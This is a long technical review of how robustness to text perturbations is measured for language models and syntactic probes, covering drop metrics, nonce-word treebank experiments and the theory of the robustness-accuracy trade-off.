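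The absolute drop measures how far a published score overstates performance on altered text. The relative drop measures the share of performance lost. Researchers on language models often call the relative drop the *performance drop rate*, and many compute it for each question before averaging. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two defects in this method. First, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 87.5 percent, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives minus 700 percent. Second, if the model got the original question wrong, the rate for any improvement is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually leave such questions out, which removes the cases where rewording helped.

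*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) defines a related measure, the *attack success rate*, as the proportion of initially correct predictions that the perturbation turns wrong. This measure ignores wrong predictions that the perturbation corrects. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording breaks 16 of those answers but corrects 6 others. The attack success rate is 20 percent, while the relative drop in the score is 12.5 percent.

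Correcting for chance matters when guessing earns a substantial score. The invented dataset that fell from 50 to 30 kept 60 percent of its raw score, but only 5 of the 25 points it had above guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measure robustness this way, as the share of above-chance performance that survives:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

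They also found that altered text pushes some models towards giving one answer almost every time, which lowers accuracy even where the model can still partly tell the cases apart. On text without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of items in MNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another. It kept 22 percent of its above-chance performance on raw accuracy, and 49 percent after the researchers corrected for the preferred answer.

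Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. They stretch the scale near 0 and 100, so a fall from 90 to 80 counts for more than a fall from 55 to 45. They suit a perturbation that makes every question harder by a fixed amount. If each dataset lost exactly 1 in log-odds, a score of 90 would fall to 77 and a score of 50 to 27, so the weaker dataset would lose more points. Cohen's *h* stretches the ends of the scale less. Ackerman and colleagues recommend it because it treats gains and losses alike and is defined at zero.

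On the log-odds scale, the top dataset in the table had the largest drop, and changing the measure can't show that the pattern is an illusion. Vanderbilt University Medical Center advises plotting differences against averages and, if a trend remains, repeating the plot with logarithms of the scores. Taking logarithms reverses the trend for these three datasets instead of removing it. Anyone who claims that the highest-scoring datasets are the most fragile therefore needs to justify their choice of scale.

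### When the arithmetic points elsewhere

Coupling makes larger drops likely on higher-scoring datasets, but a higher-scoring dataset can still lose less. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with ANLI, a harder benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models. The language model OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3 on MNLI and 61.6 on ANLI. Without nouns, it kept 70 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI and only 19 percent on ANLI. It therefore lost roughly 17 points on MNLI and 23 on ANLI, so the drop was smaller on the higher-scoring dataset in both points and proportion.

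Deleting nouns preserves neither structure nor meaning, so this result is weak evidence about the robustness of syntactic representations. But it shows that when clean scores rise, perturbed scores can rise by more. The researchers attribute this to cues in many MNLI items, such as a negation that gives away a contradiction, which remain after the nouns are deleted. A dataset can therefore look robust because it is easy to solve from such cues rather than from the meaning of its sentences.

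Measuring robustness by agreement between answers, instead of by drops in score, inherently favours high scorers. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on six datasets in 24 configurations that varied in wording, number of examples, added noise and randomness of output. They counted a model as robust on a question if its answer was the same in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in this measure, and they concluded that robustness comes with mastery of a task.

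But a model that is always right also always gives the same answer, so accuracy and agreement are necessarily linked. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with a random baseline. On a collection of film reviews where models scored 95 to 97 percent, the baseline predicted agreement on 33 to 54 percent of the questions, and the models reached 81 to 94 percent. However, the baseline assumes that the 24 answers to a question are independent. If some questions are easy and others hard, a model's answers will agree far more often than the baseline predicts. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors cluster on particular questions, but not that mastery produces robustness.

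### Do the best models depend most on wording?

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the idea that strong performance goes with fragility. The study used 500 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (more difficult mathematics). One language model reworded the problems, and another discarded any rewording that changed the correct answer. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered the original problems and the remaining rewordings.

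An answer counted as *lost* if the model was right on the original and wrong on at least one rewording, and as *gained* if it was wrong on the original and right on at least one rewording. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, answers lost minus answers gained rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original wording (correlation 0.98, slope 1.08). Weak models tended to gain more answers than they lost, while strong models lost far more than they gained. Thakur and colleagues concluded that the scores of the best models on a benchmark depend most on the wording they happened to get.

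A straight line doesn't require that. Let *R* now stand for accuracy on the original wording, as a fraction. Suppose every model loses the same share *a* of its right answers and gains the same share *b* of its wrong ones. Then

gap = *aR* − *b*(1 − *R*) = (*a* + *b*)*R* − *b*.

This is a straight line in *R*, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though all the models are equally fragile. The line fitted to the 24 pairs would correspond to an *a* of about 0.61 and a *b* of about 0.47.

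The actual shares are far from fixed. The published figures give shares of right answers lost from 59 to 100 percent and shares of wrong answers gained from 41 to 88 percent. A correlation of 0.98 is thus compatible with very different degrees of fragility. On GSM8K the differences run against the study's headline:

| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Points lost | Points gained | Share of right answers broken |
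|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8 | 56.8 | 4.2 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4 | 55.2 | 5.8 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2 | 71.0 | 12.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 63.8 | 14.8 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0 | 46.6 | 40.6 | 97% |

The three weakest models lost the fewest points but the largest shares of their correct answers. GPT-OSS-20B lost 11 more points than Mistral-7B, but two in five of its correct answers stayed correct through every rewording, compared with about one in seventeen for Mistral-7B.

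All eight models scored lowest on MATH-Hard and lost the largest share of their correct answers there. Measured in points, though, five of the eight dropped most on the benchmark where they scored highest.

Benchmarks are harder to compare because the number of rewordings varied. Problems had between 3 and 92, with an average of about 20, and MMLU problems had more than the others. Each additional rewording is another chance to break an answer, and a single rewording revealed only 30 percent of the problems whose answers changed under the full set. The extra rewordings on MMLU can't explain why MATH-Hard lost larger shares, but they may account for some of the points lost on MMLU.

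Counting any failure among many rewordings also creates a gap by itself. If a model independently has a 90 percent chance of answering each wording correctly, including the original, its average accuracy doesn't drop. But with twenty rewordings, it would get the original right and at least one rewording wrong on 79 questions in 100, which count as losses. It would get the original wrong and at least one rewording right on 10, which count as gains. A model with a 10 percent chance would have 10 losses and 79 gains. With a single rewording, each model would have 9 losses and 9 gains, and the gap would vanish.

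The shares in the table have the same weakness. If errors were independent across twenty rewordings, a model with GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy would get at least one rewording wrong for about 66 percent of the problems it first answered correctly, and a model with Mistral-7B's accuracy would do so for practically all of them. The observed shares are close to this, at 60 and 94 percent. The estimate is crude because real problems differ in difficulty, but it means the reversed ranking doesn't prove that weak models are more sensitive to wording. Comparing average accuracy on the original and reworded problems would be a better test.

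Wording has some real effect, because chance can't explain why the models largely agreed on which rewordings did the most damage. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9 percent of right answers wrong, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7 percent. The size of the gap is less certain, because the average fell from 17 points to between 7 and 10 when Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and grade the rewordings. No human checked the grading, and they acknowledge that a grader more lenient in one direction would distort the gap.

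### What a user loses, and what would go beyond arithmetic

Lost answers matter to a user, whatever the arithmetic behind them. GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8 percent of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.0 percent in every wording tried. Anyone who took the first figure as a guarantee for all wordings would be badly misled, and more so than with a model that started at 48 percent. The same distinction between absolute and relative change arises in medicine. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* describes how a treatment with a constant relative effect can give a larger absolute benefit to patients at higher risk. That absolute benefit still matters to a patient deciding whether to take a drug.

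However, the size of the drop is a poor guide to choosing between models. Mistral-7B lost fewer points than GPT-OSS-20B but solved only 2.8 percent of the problems in every wording. For a user worried about rewording, the models' scores on the reworded problems are a more useful comparison.

The clearest evidence that robustness conflicts with performance would be a reversal, in which datasets with higher clean scores have lower perturbed scores. For example, one dataset might fall from 90 to 40 while another falls from 70 to 50. This can't happen if every dataset loses the same number of points, loses the same proportion of its score or falls to the same floor. A reversal across many datasets would be hard to explain by chance, though differences in sentence length or genre could still cause it.

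Without a reversal, evidence of a trade-off would require datasets with higher clean scores to lose a larger share of their above-chance performance. The experimenter should average over the same number of altered versions for each dataset, so that the result doesn't depend on the worst-case search. To limit regression to the mean, they could measure the clean score on one half of the test sentences and the drop on the other.

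Goldsmith and colleagues also suggest that stroke researchers fit rival explanations to some of their data and test which best predicts the rest. The same approach would work here. A constant loss, a proportional loss and a drop to a floor score each predict a new corpus's perturbed score from its clean score. An explanation that says high performance brings extra fragility would have to predict the new scores better than all three. Effective robustness, which researchers measure when they test models on new kinds of text, similarly starts by comparing a model's actual score with the score predicted from its clean performance.

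## Does a drop under word substitution mean the syntax was fragile?

A probe may fail to recover a sentence's tree after word substitution for three reasons. The model's vectors may no longer contain the tree. The vectors may still contain it, but the probe may have relied on cues from word meaning that the substitution removed. Or the new sentence may be ungrammatical, so the original tree is no longer the correct answer. Only in the first case was the representation of syntax fragile. The six-corpus study can't separate these cases, but tests with nonsense sentences can partly do so.

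### Trees of invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Maudslay and Cotterell named their test after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's poem full of invented words. They randomly replaced words in the test sentences of EWT, the English web treebank, with *pseudowords*, which look like English but mean nothing. They added regular English endings to the pseudowords, and each one replaced a word with the same detailed part-of-speech tag, such as plural noun. The annotated trees stayed the same.

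They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they scored by Spearman correlation. The second, the *perceptron probe*, learns distances of the same form but is trained directly to get the links of the tree right. They scored it by UUAS.

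Every combination of probe and model did worse on the pseudowords. With the perceptron probe, models lost an average of 15.4 points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions. The results were weaker with the structural probe. A baseline that predicts the most common links for a sentence of a given length, regardless of its words, scores the same on both versions of the text. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 scored by linking each word to the next.

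Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that syntactic probes rely partly on meaning, but they draw no conclusion about the models. They write that this would require training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, and they had too few pseudowords to do so. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way around this shortage. The method shuffles the real nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a large web corpus among positions with the same detailed part-of-speech tag, which produces enough nonsense sentences for training.

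Pseudowords also remove some grammatical information along with the meaning, and part of the drop may reflect that. A model's training data contains "mouse" as a noun many times, but the model can classify an invented word only by its ending and its neighbours. Unusual words within ordinary text seem to do much less harm. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of two linked words made little difference to whether a probe found the link. They expect probes to perform better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. But even an unexpected word in a real sentence usually fits its context, so their result doesn't contradict the Jabberwocky test.

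### Real words in nonsense sentences

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, built nonsense sentences from real words instead. Their method, SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies), works on treebanks in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. It replaces a content word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same type of link to its *head* (the word it depends on) and the same types of link to the words that depend on it. For example, a verb with a subject and an object can be replaced only by a verb that has both somewhere else in the treebank.

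The program then looks up the right form of the new word and applies language-specific rules. In English, for example, "an" becomes "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple". The program replaced 38 percent of all English words and punctuation marks, and between 36 and 47 percent in the other languages.

The substituted sentences aren't always grammatical. "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". Human annotators accepted 78 percent of a sample of English nonce sentences, 73 percent of the German and 87 percent of the French. They accepted 36 percent of the English, 10 percent of the German and none of the French sentences from an older method that matches only parts of speech and word forms. The samples were small, with 39 English and 30 French sentences.

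The probe in this study has two linear maps, one for finding heads and one for labelling the links. The *unlabeled attachment score*, or UAS, is the share of words whose head the probe identifies. Unlike UUAS, it depends on the direction of each link. For mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, SPUD's replacements lowered English UAS from 74.2 to 70.4. When Arps and colleagues dropped the dependency constraints and matched little more than parts of speech, it fell to 66.0. More than half of the total drop of about 8 points came from putting words into syntactic contexts that may not suit them. In German, ignoring the constraints lowered UAS by only 1.3 points more.

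The coPOS method of the six-corpus study also matched only parts of speech, although its replacements were synonyms, which are more likely to fit. Replacing 38 percent of the words in EWT lowered the UAS of mBERT's probe by about 4 points, while replacing one word with a synonym lowered the UUAS of BERT's linear probe by about 45 points on average over six corpora. Grammar is unlikely to explain that gap. The models and scores differ, but two differences in design probably matter more. SPUD draws its replacements at random instead of keeping the most damaging version, and its probe works on words and pairs of words instead of the whole sentence at once.

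### What the context adds

Even the 4-point drop may have little to do with the syntax tree encoded in the vectors. Arps and colleagues also trained a probe on mBERT's embedding layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on the words around it. These vectors can't contain the sentence's tree, so the probe can only use how each word usually behaves. It correctly identified 45.6 percent of the English heads in ordinary text and 3.5 points fewer in nonce text, almost the same loss as for the contextual vectors. Accuracy also fell by 2.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the language, for a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing about language.

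Subtracting the embedding layer's UAS from mBERT's gives a rough measure of what context adds:

| Treebank | mBERT's lead on ordinary text | mBERT's lead on nonce text |
|---|---|---|
| German | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Russian | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| English | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| French | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| Arabic | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The lead hardly changed in English and Russian, grew in German, and shrank by about 1.5 points in French and Arabic. So most of the drop could come from cues in individual words, and the part of the tree that mBERT derives from context may have been preserved. The subtraction assumes that both probes rely equally on the word cues. If the contextual probe relies on them less, more of its loss must come from something else.

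### Finding links and labelling them

mGPT, a multilingual model that predicts each word from the preceding ones, lost more than mBERT. Its UAS fell by 7.3 points on average over the five languages, compared with 4.4 for mBERT. Arps and colleagues attribute the difference to mGPT's one-sided view of the sentence. When a word's head comes later, the vector for the word can't reflect it.

Word substitution hurt labelling less than it hurt finding heads. Label accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points for mBERT and 4.5 for mGPT. A word alone is often enough to predict its label, since some nouns are usually subjects and others usually objects, and the embedding layer already got 65 to 75 percent of the labels right. English GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern, dropping 4.5 points on labels and 3.6 on heads. Its UAS was only 53.1 before substitution, which left less room for a drop.

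These results are also weak evidence against the claim that better models lose more. mBERT found more heads than mGPT in four of the five languages, and its UAS fell less in all five. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which also differ in size, training text and vocabulary.

### Do the highest-scoring treebanks lose most?

SPUD's five treebanks allow a test of the dataset-level claim that the six-corpus study suggested. These are the UAS results, with relative drops calculated from the published scores:

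| Treebank | mBERT clean score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | mGPT clean score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 4.0% | 84.2 | 6.8 | 8.1% |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 5.8% | 69.6 | 6.2 | 8.9% |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 4.2% | 75.6 | 5.4 | 7.1% |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 5.1% | 58.9 | 5.5 | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 11.6% | 59.5 | 12.6 | 21.2% |

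Arabic has the largest drop, in points and in proportion, although it has the lowest clean score for mBERT and nearly the lowest for mGPT. German, the highest-scoring treebank, never has the largest drop. The correlation between clean score and absolute drop is −0.86 for mBERT and −0.41 for mGPT, and it is also negative for label accuracy and for the score that requires both head and label to be right. Since the drop is the clean score minus the nonce score, arithmetic alone would tend to make these correlations positive. For mBERT, each extra point of clean score is associated with about 1.2 extra points on nonce text.

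Arabic accounts for much of this. Without it, mBERT's correlation weakens to −0.32 and mGPT's turns positive, at 0.65, because German then has mGPT's largest drop in points. In relative terms, mGPT's largest drop among the four remaining languages is in English, which also has the lowest clean score. Four treebanks are too few to conclude much from either measure.

The Arabic drop may not reflect a lack of robustness either. SPUD replaced 47 percent of the Arabic words and punctuation marks, the highest share of the five languages. It also has almost no rules specific to Arabic, and the annotators who judged grammaticality didn't rate any Arabic sentences. The share of replaced words can't fully explain the drop, because mBERT's drop is still largest in Arabic when each language's drop is divided by that share.

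Treebank size also complicates the comparison. The German probe had about 2.8 million words of training text and the English one about 205,000. mGPT's clean scores decrease in the same order as treebank size, from German through Russian, French and Arabic to English. A probe with more training data may both score higher and depend less on particular words, which would produce a negative correlation whatever the model's vectors were like. The six-corpus study may have the same problem, so neither pattern across treebanks is good evidence about representations.

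### The same change in the vectors and in the output

Researchers can also measure a substitution's effect on a model without a probe. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages in six ways, including typing errors, synonyms and shuffled word order. For four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), they compared each model's output with its hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to the output.

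Even two measures of output disagreed. One was the share of the generated text that changed, and the other was *negative log-likelihood*, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Replacing 30 percent of GPT-2's *tokens* (the words and word fragments a model splits text into) changed its output about as much as replacing 30 percent of whole words (0.58 and 0.57). But negative log-likelihood rose from 3.9 to 8.6 for tokens and only to 7.4 for words. When the share of random characters grew from 30 to 50 percent, the output changed more but negative log-likelihood fell.

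Chan and colleagues compared hidden states using *centered kernel alignment*, which measures how similar two sets of vectors are in their overall geometry. Typing errors and random characters changed the geometry most, though readers can usually understand text with typing errors. Shuffling the words in a stretch of text changed it comparatively little, even though shuffling destroys the syntax there. If this result is right, similar vectors do not guarantee that the syntax has survived. In the six-corpus study, too, the vectors barely changed while the probes' scores fell sharply.

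However, part of the contrast is an artefact. A typing error can split one token into several, which shifts every later token to a new position, so the comparison pairs vectors for different words. Synonyms and whole-word replacements have the same problem, whereas shuffling keeps the number of tokens constant. Chan and colleagues cut all passages to the same length, but this doesn't restore the alignment.

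The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. With 30 percent of tokens replaced, negative log-likelihood rose by about 0.86 more for the Qwen models than for GPT-2. The Qwen models predicted ordinary text better, so by this measure the better models look more fragile. But GPT-2's hidden states changed more in *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many independent directions the vectors vary in. GPT-2's negative log-likelihood also rose more than Qwen's under shuffling. The two families split text into different tokens, so their likelihoods aren't strictly comparable.

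None of these measures concerns syntax trees. The experiment can show that a change in output is a poor proxy for a change in the vectors, but it can't show which changes damaged the representation of syntax. It gives one more reason to keep worst-case and average results separate. GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose to 8.5 when the researchers chose replacement tokens at random, and to 11.0 when they chose tokens for the same positions to do as much damage as possible.

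### Large language models without familiar words

Another approach tests the model's own answers instead of using a probe. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) showed six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters ten labelled examples and asked whether a further sentence was grammatical. Some of the grammar rules came from real languages, such as the passive, while others were artificial and depended on counting, such as putting "doesn't" in fifth place. In one version, the researchers replaced every English word with an invented one.

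Accuracy was closer to chance on the invented words. The models still did better on natural rules than on counting rules, but by a smaller margin. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues located the 1 percent of neurons that most influenced answers about natural rules in ordinary English. Fixing these neurons at their average activity also lowered accuracy on natural rules with invented words, more than it did on counting rules. The models thus used some of the same neurons whether or not the words meant anything, though less successfully when they didn't. The lower scores alone therefore don't show that the syntax was fragile.

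It is less certain how much grammar that machinery handles. The researchers made the ungrammatical examples for natural rules by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could get these right by using the ten examples to learn which words never come last.

Other recent work looks for grammar in the vectors while controlling for meaning. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), Li and Kim averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then classified new sentences along the line between the two averages. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn grammar by itself. It separated the two kinds of sentence in a wide range of the 25 models tested, and it worked on grammatical phenomena other than those used to fit it. Properties such as plausibility and truth couldn't fully account for the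 result. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe told grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did, while the probabilities were better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

These studies suggest that grammar and meaning are only partly separate in the vectors. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that subtracting the syntactic component of a sentence's vector also affected measures of its meaning. The syntactic component will therefore probably shift somewhat whenever the words change, even if the tree can still be recovered.

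### What a probe can establish

The dispute over probes predates these experiments and is still open. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) reviews objections to probes. The most relevant to interpreting a drop is that a probe misses any information the vectors encode in a form it cannot decode. After a word substitution, the vectors might still encode the syntax tree, but in such a form.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, partly answer the objection that probes find only what they were trained to find. They trained structural probes on ordinary tree distances for 13 large language models and tested them on questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". In both, a single link joins the second pronoun to the verb after it. In all 13 models, the probes placed these two words closer together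 in the first question and farther apart in the second than in "What did she see him eat?". The training distances are equal, so the difference has to come from the models' vectors.

Chen and Chin also replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb with one from another question. In 8 of the 13 models, this shifted later vectors as their grammatical theory predicts, which is evidence of a causal effect inside the network. They leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on this effect. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it does. For three syntax probes, it found no significant overall relation between how accurately the probe recovered trees from a model and how well the model did on tests of grammar.

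Rozner and Shain propose a method that doesn't need a probe. They train a model briefly on a single altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and check where else "glam" becomes more probable. If the change spreads to other sentences about the bird but not to those about ducking, the model treats the bird uses of "duck" as one category. The spread separated two meanings of the ending "-er" with a score of 0.89 in the trained RoBERTa-large and 0.52 in an untrained copy (chance is 0.5). Other methods, by contrast, have found apparent structure even in untrained networks. Rozner and Shain's experiments used meaningful sentences, so they don't yet show whether such categories survive when the surrounding words are nonsense.

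For probes trained on ordinary text, success on nonsense is more informative than failure. mBERT's probe kept most of its lead over context-free vectors after SPUD replaced more than a third of the words, which is good evidence that the contextual vectors still contained much of the syntax tree. The larger drops with coPOS and pseudowords don't show that the tree was lost, because a probe that depends on familiar words would produce these drops even if the tree were intact.

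## Is there a theoretical reason why robust and accurate models should differ?

In theory, robust and accurate models must differ for some kinds of data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to small changes, even with unlimited training data. Later work showed that the conflict disappears under conditions that several image benchmarks appear to meet. Whether text meets them depends on which changes to the text we should expect a model to handle.

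This literature measures robustness by *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker makes the most damaging change within some limit.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each example in the constructed problem has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 features. The first feature equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other *d* features follows a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

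With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95 percent of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature gives it only 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the first is therefore more accurate on ordinary data than one that uses only the first.

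Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to *ε* = 2*η*, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip the first feature, which is always 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive example moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for negative examples, and the averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this problem, not just the one that averages. If *p* is at least 0.5 but below 1, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2*η*, then any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has a robust accuracy of at most

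*pδ* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95 the limit is 19*δ*:

| Ordinary accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The proof considers examples in which the first feature indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. In ordinary data, 5 percent of examples have this conflict, and the weak features are right. After the attack, 95 percent have it, and the first feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it follows the first feature equally often in both. To reach 99 percent accuracy on ordinary data, it can be wrong on only 1 percent of examples, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Following it that often under attack gives the right answer on a fifth of 95 percent of examples, or 19 percent.

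For one common type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues also calculated the effect of training. Ordinary training gives an ordinary accuracy above 99 percent and a robust accuracy below 1 percent. Adversarial training makes the classifier drop the weak features, and both figures become *p*. With *p* = 0.95, this is a training-level trade-off in the strict sense, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 4 points and raises robust accuracy by at least 94 points.

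Their experiments on images showed a similar loss of accuracy in some cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training against changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2 to 79.6 percent and raised robust accuracy from 0 to 41.9 percent. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, training against changes of up to 0.1 of the range raised robust accuracy from 29.5 to 95.1 percent and left ordinary accuracy at about 99.3 percent. With few training examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST.

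### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. The *natural error* is the share of ordinary inputs that it gets wrong. The *boundary error* is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, that an allowed perturbation can push them across. Then

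robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is 100 percent minus the clean score, and the robust error is 100 percent minus the worst-case perturbed score. The boundary error is the robust error minus the natural error, which is the absolute drop in score. This relationship is true of every classifier by definition, so it doesn't imply that either the natural or the boundary error grows when the other shrinks.

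To show that robustness and accuracy can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into segments of length *ε*, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. The best classifier for ordinary inputs has a natural error of 0, but every point lies within *ε* of a boundary, so an attacker who can move points by *ε* raises its robust error to 100 percent. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50 percent each. However, the attacker moves points into segments where the other label is correct. Robust error is still measured against the original label, so a correct answer at the new point counts as an error.

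Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of

*φ*(*f*(*X*)*Y*) + max *φ*(*f*(*X*)*f*(*X*′)/*λ*),

where the maximum runs over all inputs *X*′ within *ε* of *X*. Here *f*(*X*) is a number whose sign is the classifier's answer, *Y* is the correct label, and *φ* is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows, such as max(0, 1 − *a*). The first term is small when the answer matches the label. The second is small when the answer stays the same under the worst perturbation. It doesn't involve the label, so a classifier that confidently gives every input the same answer can reduce it to zero. A large *λ* favours ordinary accuracy and a small one favours stability.

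TRADES, which lets users adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness, won first place among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition on attacks and defences for image classifiers. Adjusting this balance is thus useful in practice, but that doesn't prove that the data make a trade-off unavoidable.

### If the right answer never changes

Suppose every input has one correct answer and no allowed perturbation changes it. Then a classifier that gives the correct answer on every input, original or perturbed, is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If robust training still lowers accuracy, the cause must be too little data, a type of model that can't represent the correct classifier, or a training method that fails to find it.

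The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed doesn't meet this condition. The features of the two classes overlap, so no classifier can always be right. The attack changes each feature only slightly, but over 10,000 features the changes add up to the whole distance between the centres of the two classes. In ordinary data, weak features like those of an altered example would typically favour the wrong label by tens of millions to one, while the first feature favours the right label by only 19 to one. The wrong label is therefore the best guess for the altered input, judged by ordinary data.

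Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are *r-separated*, meaning that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation smaller than *r* leaves an input less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

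The researchers then measured the distances between images from different classes in four collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differed by 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks in experiments typically change each value by up to 0.031. Classes in the other three collections were also separated by more than twice the usual attack size, once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and mislabelled images. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification isn't intrinsic.

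The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that one can be trained. Finding the nearest class requires knowing every possible input of each class, and a finite sample can't rule out pairs of inputs from different classes that are closer together than any it contains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can miss such pairs, but argue that the pairs must be rare.

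Their experiments suggest why training falls short. On CIFAR-10, a network trained adversarially classified almost all its training images correctly, and about 93 percent of them under attack. Much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images, where it scored 83.5 percent, and 43.5 percent under attack. Ordinary training scored 93.8 and 0 percent. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES from 91.9 to 94.1 percent on clean images and from 54.4 to 62.4 percent under attack. Ordinary training without dropout still reached 95.9 percent on clean images, so dropout recovered only part of the lost clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

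Limited capacity is another possible cause. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, cite a result by Nakkiran in which linear classifiers can't have both low ordinary error and low error under attack. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the classifiers being too simple. Morris and colleagues instead studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They proved that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √*ε* of the boundary of the best ordinary one, or within a constant times *ε* if the ordinary classifier's boundary is smooth. The two classifiers give different answers for the inputs that lie between their boundaries, and the number of such inputs depends on the data.

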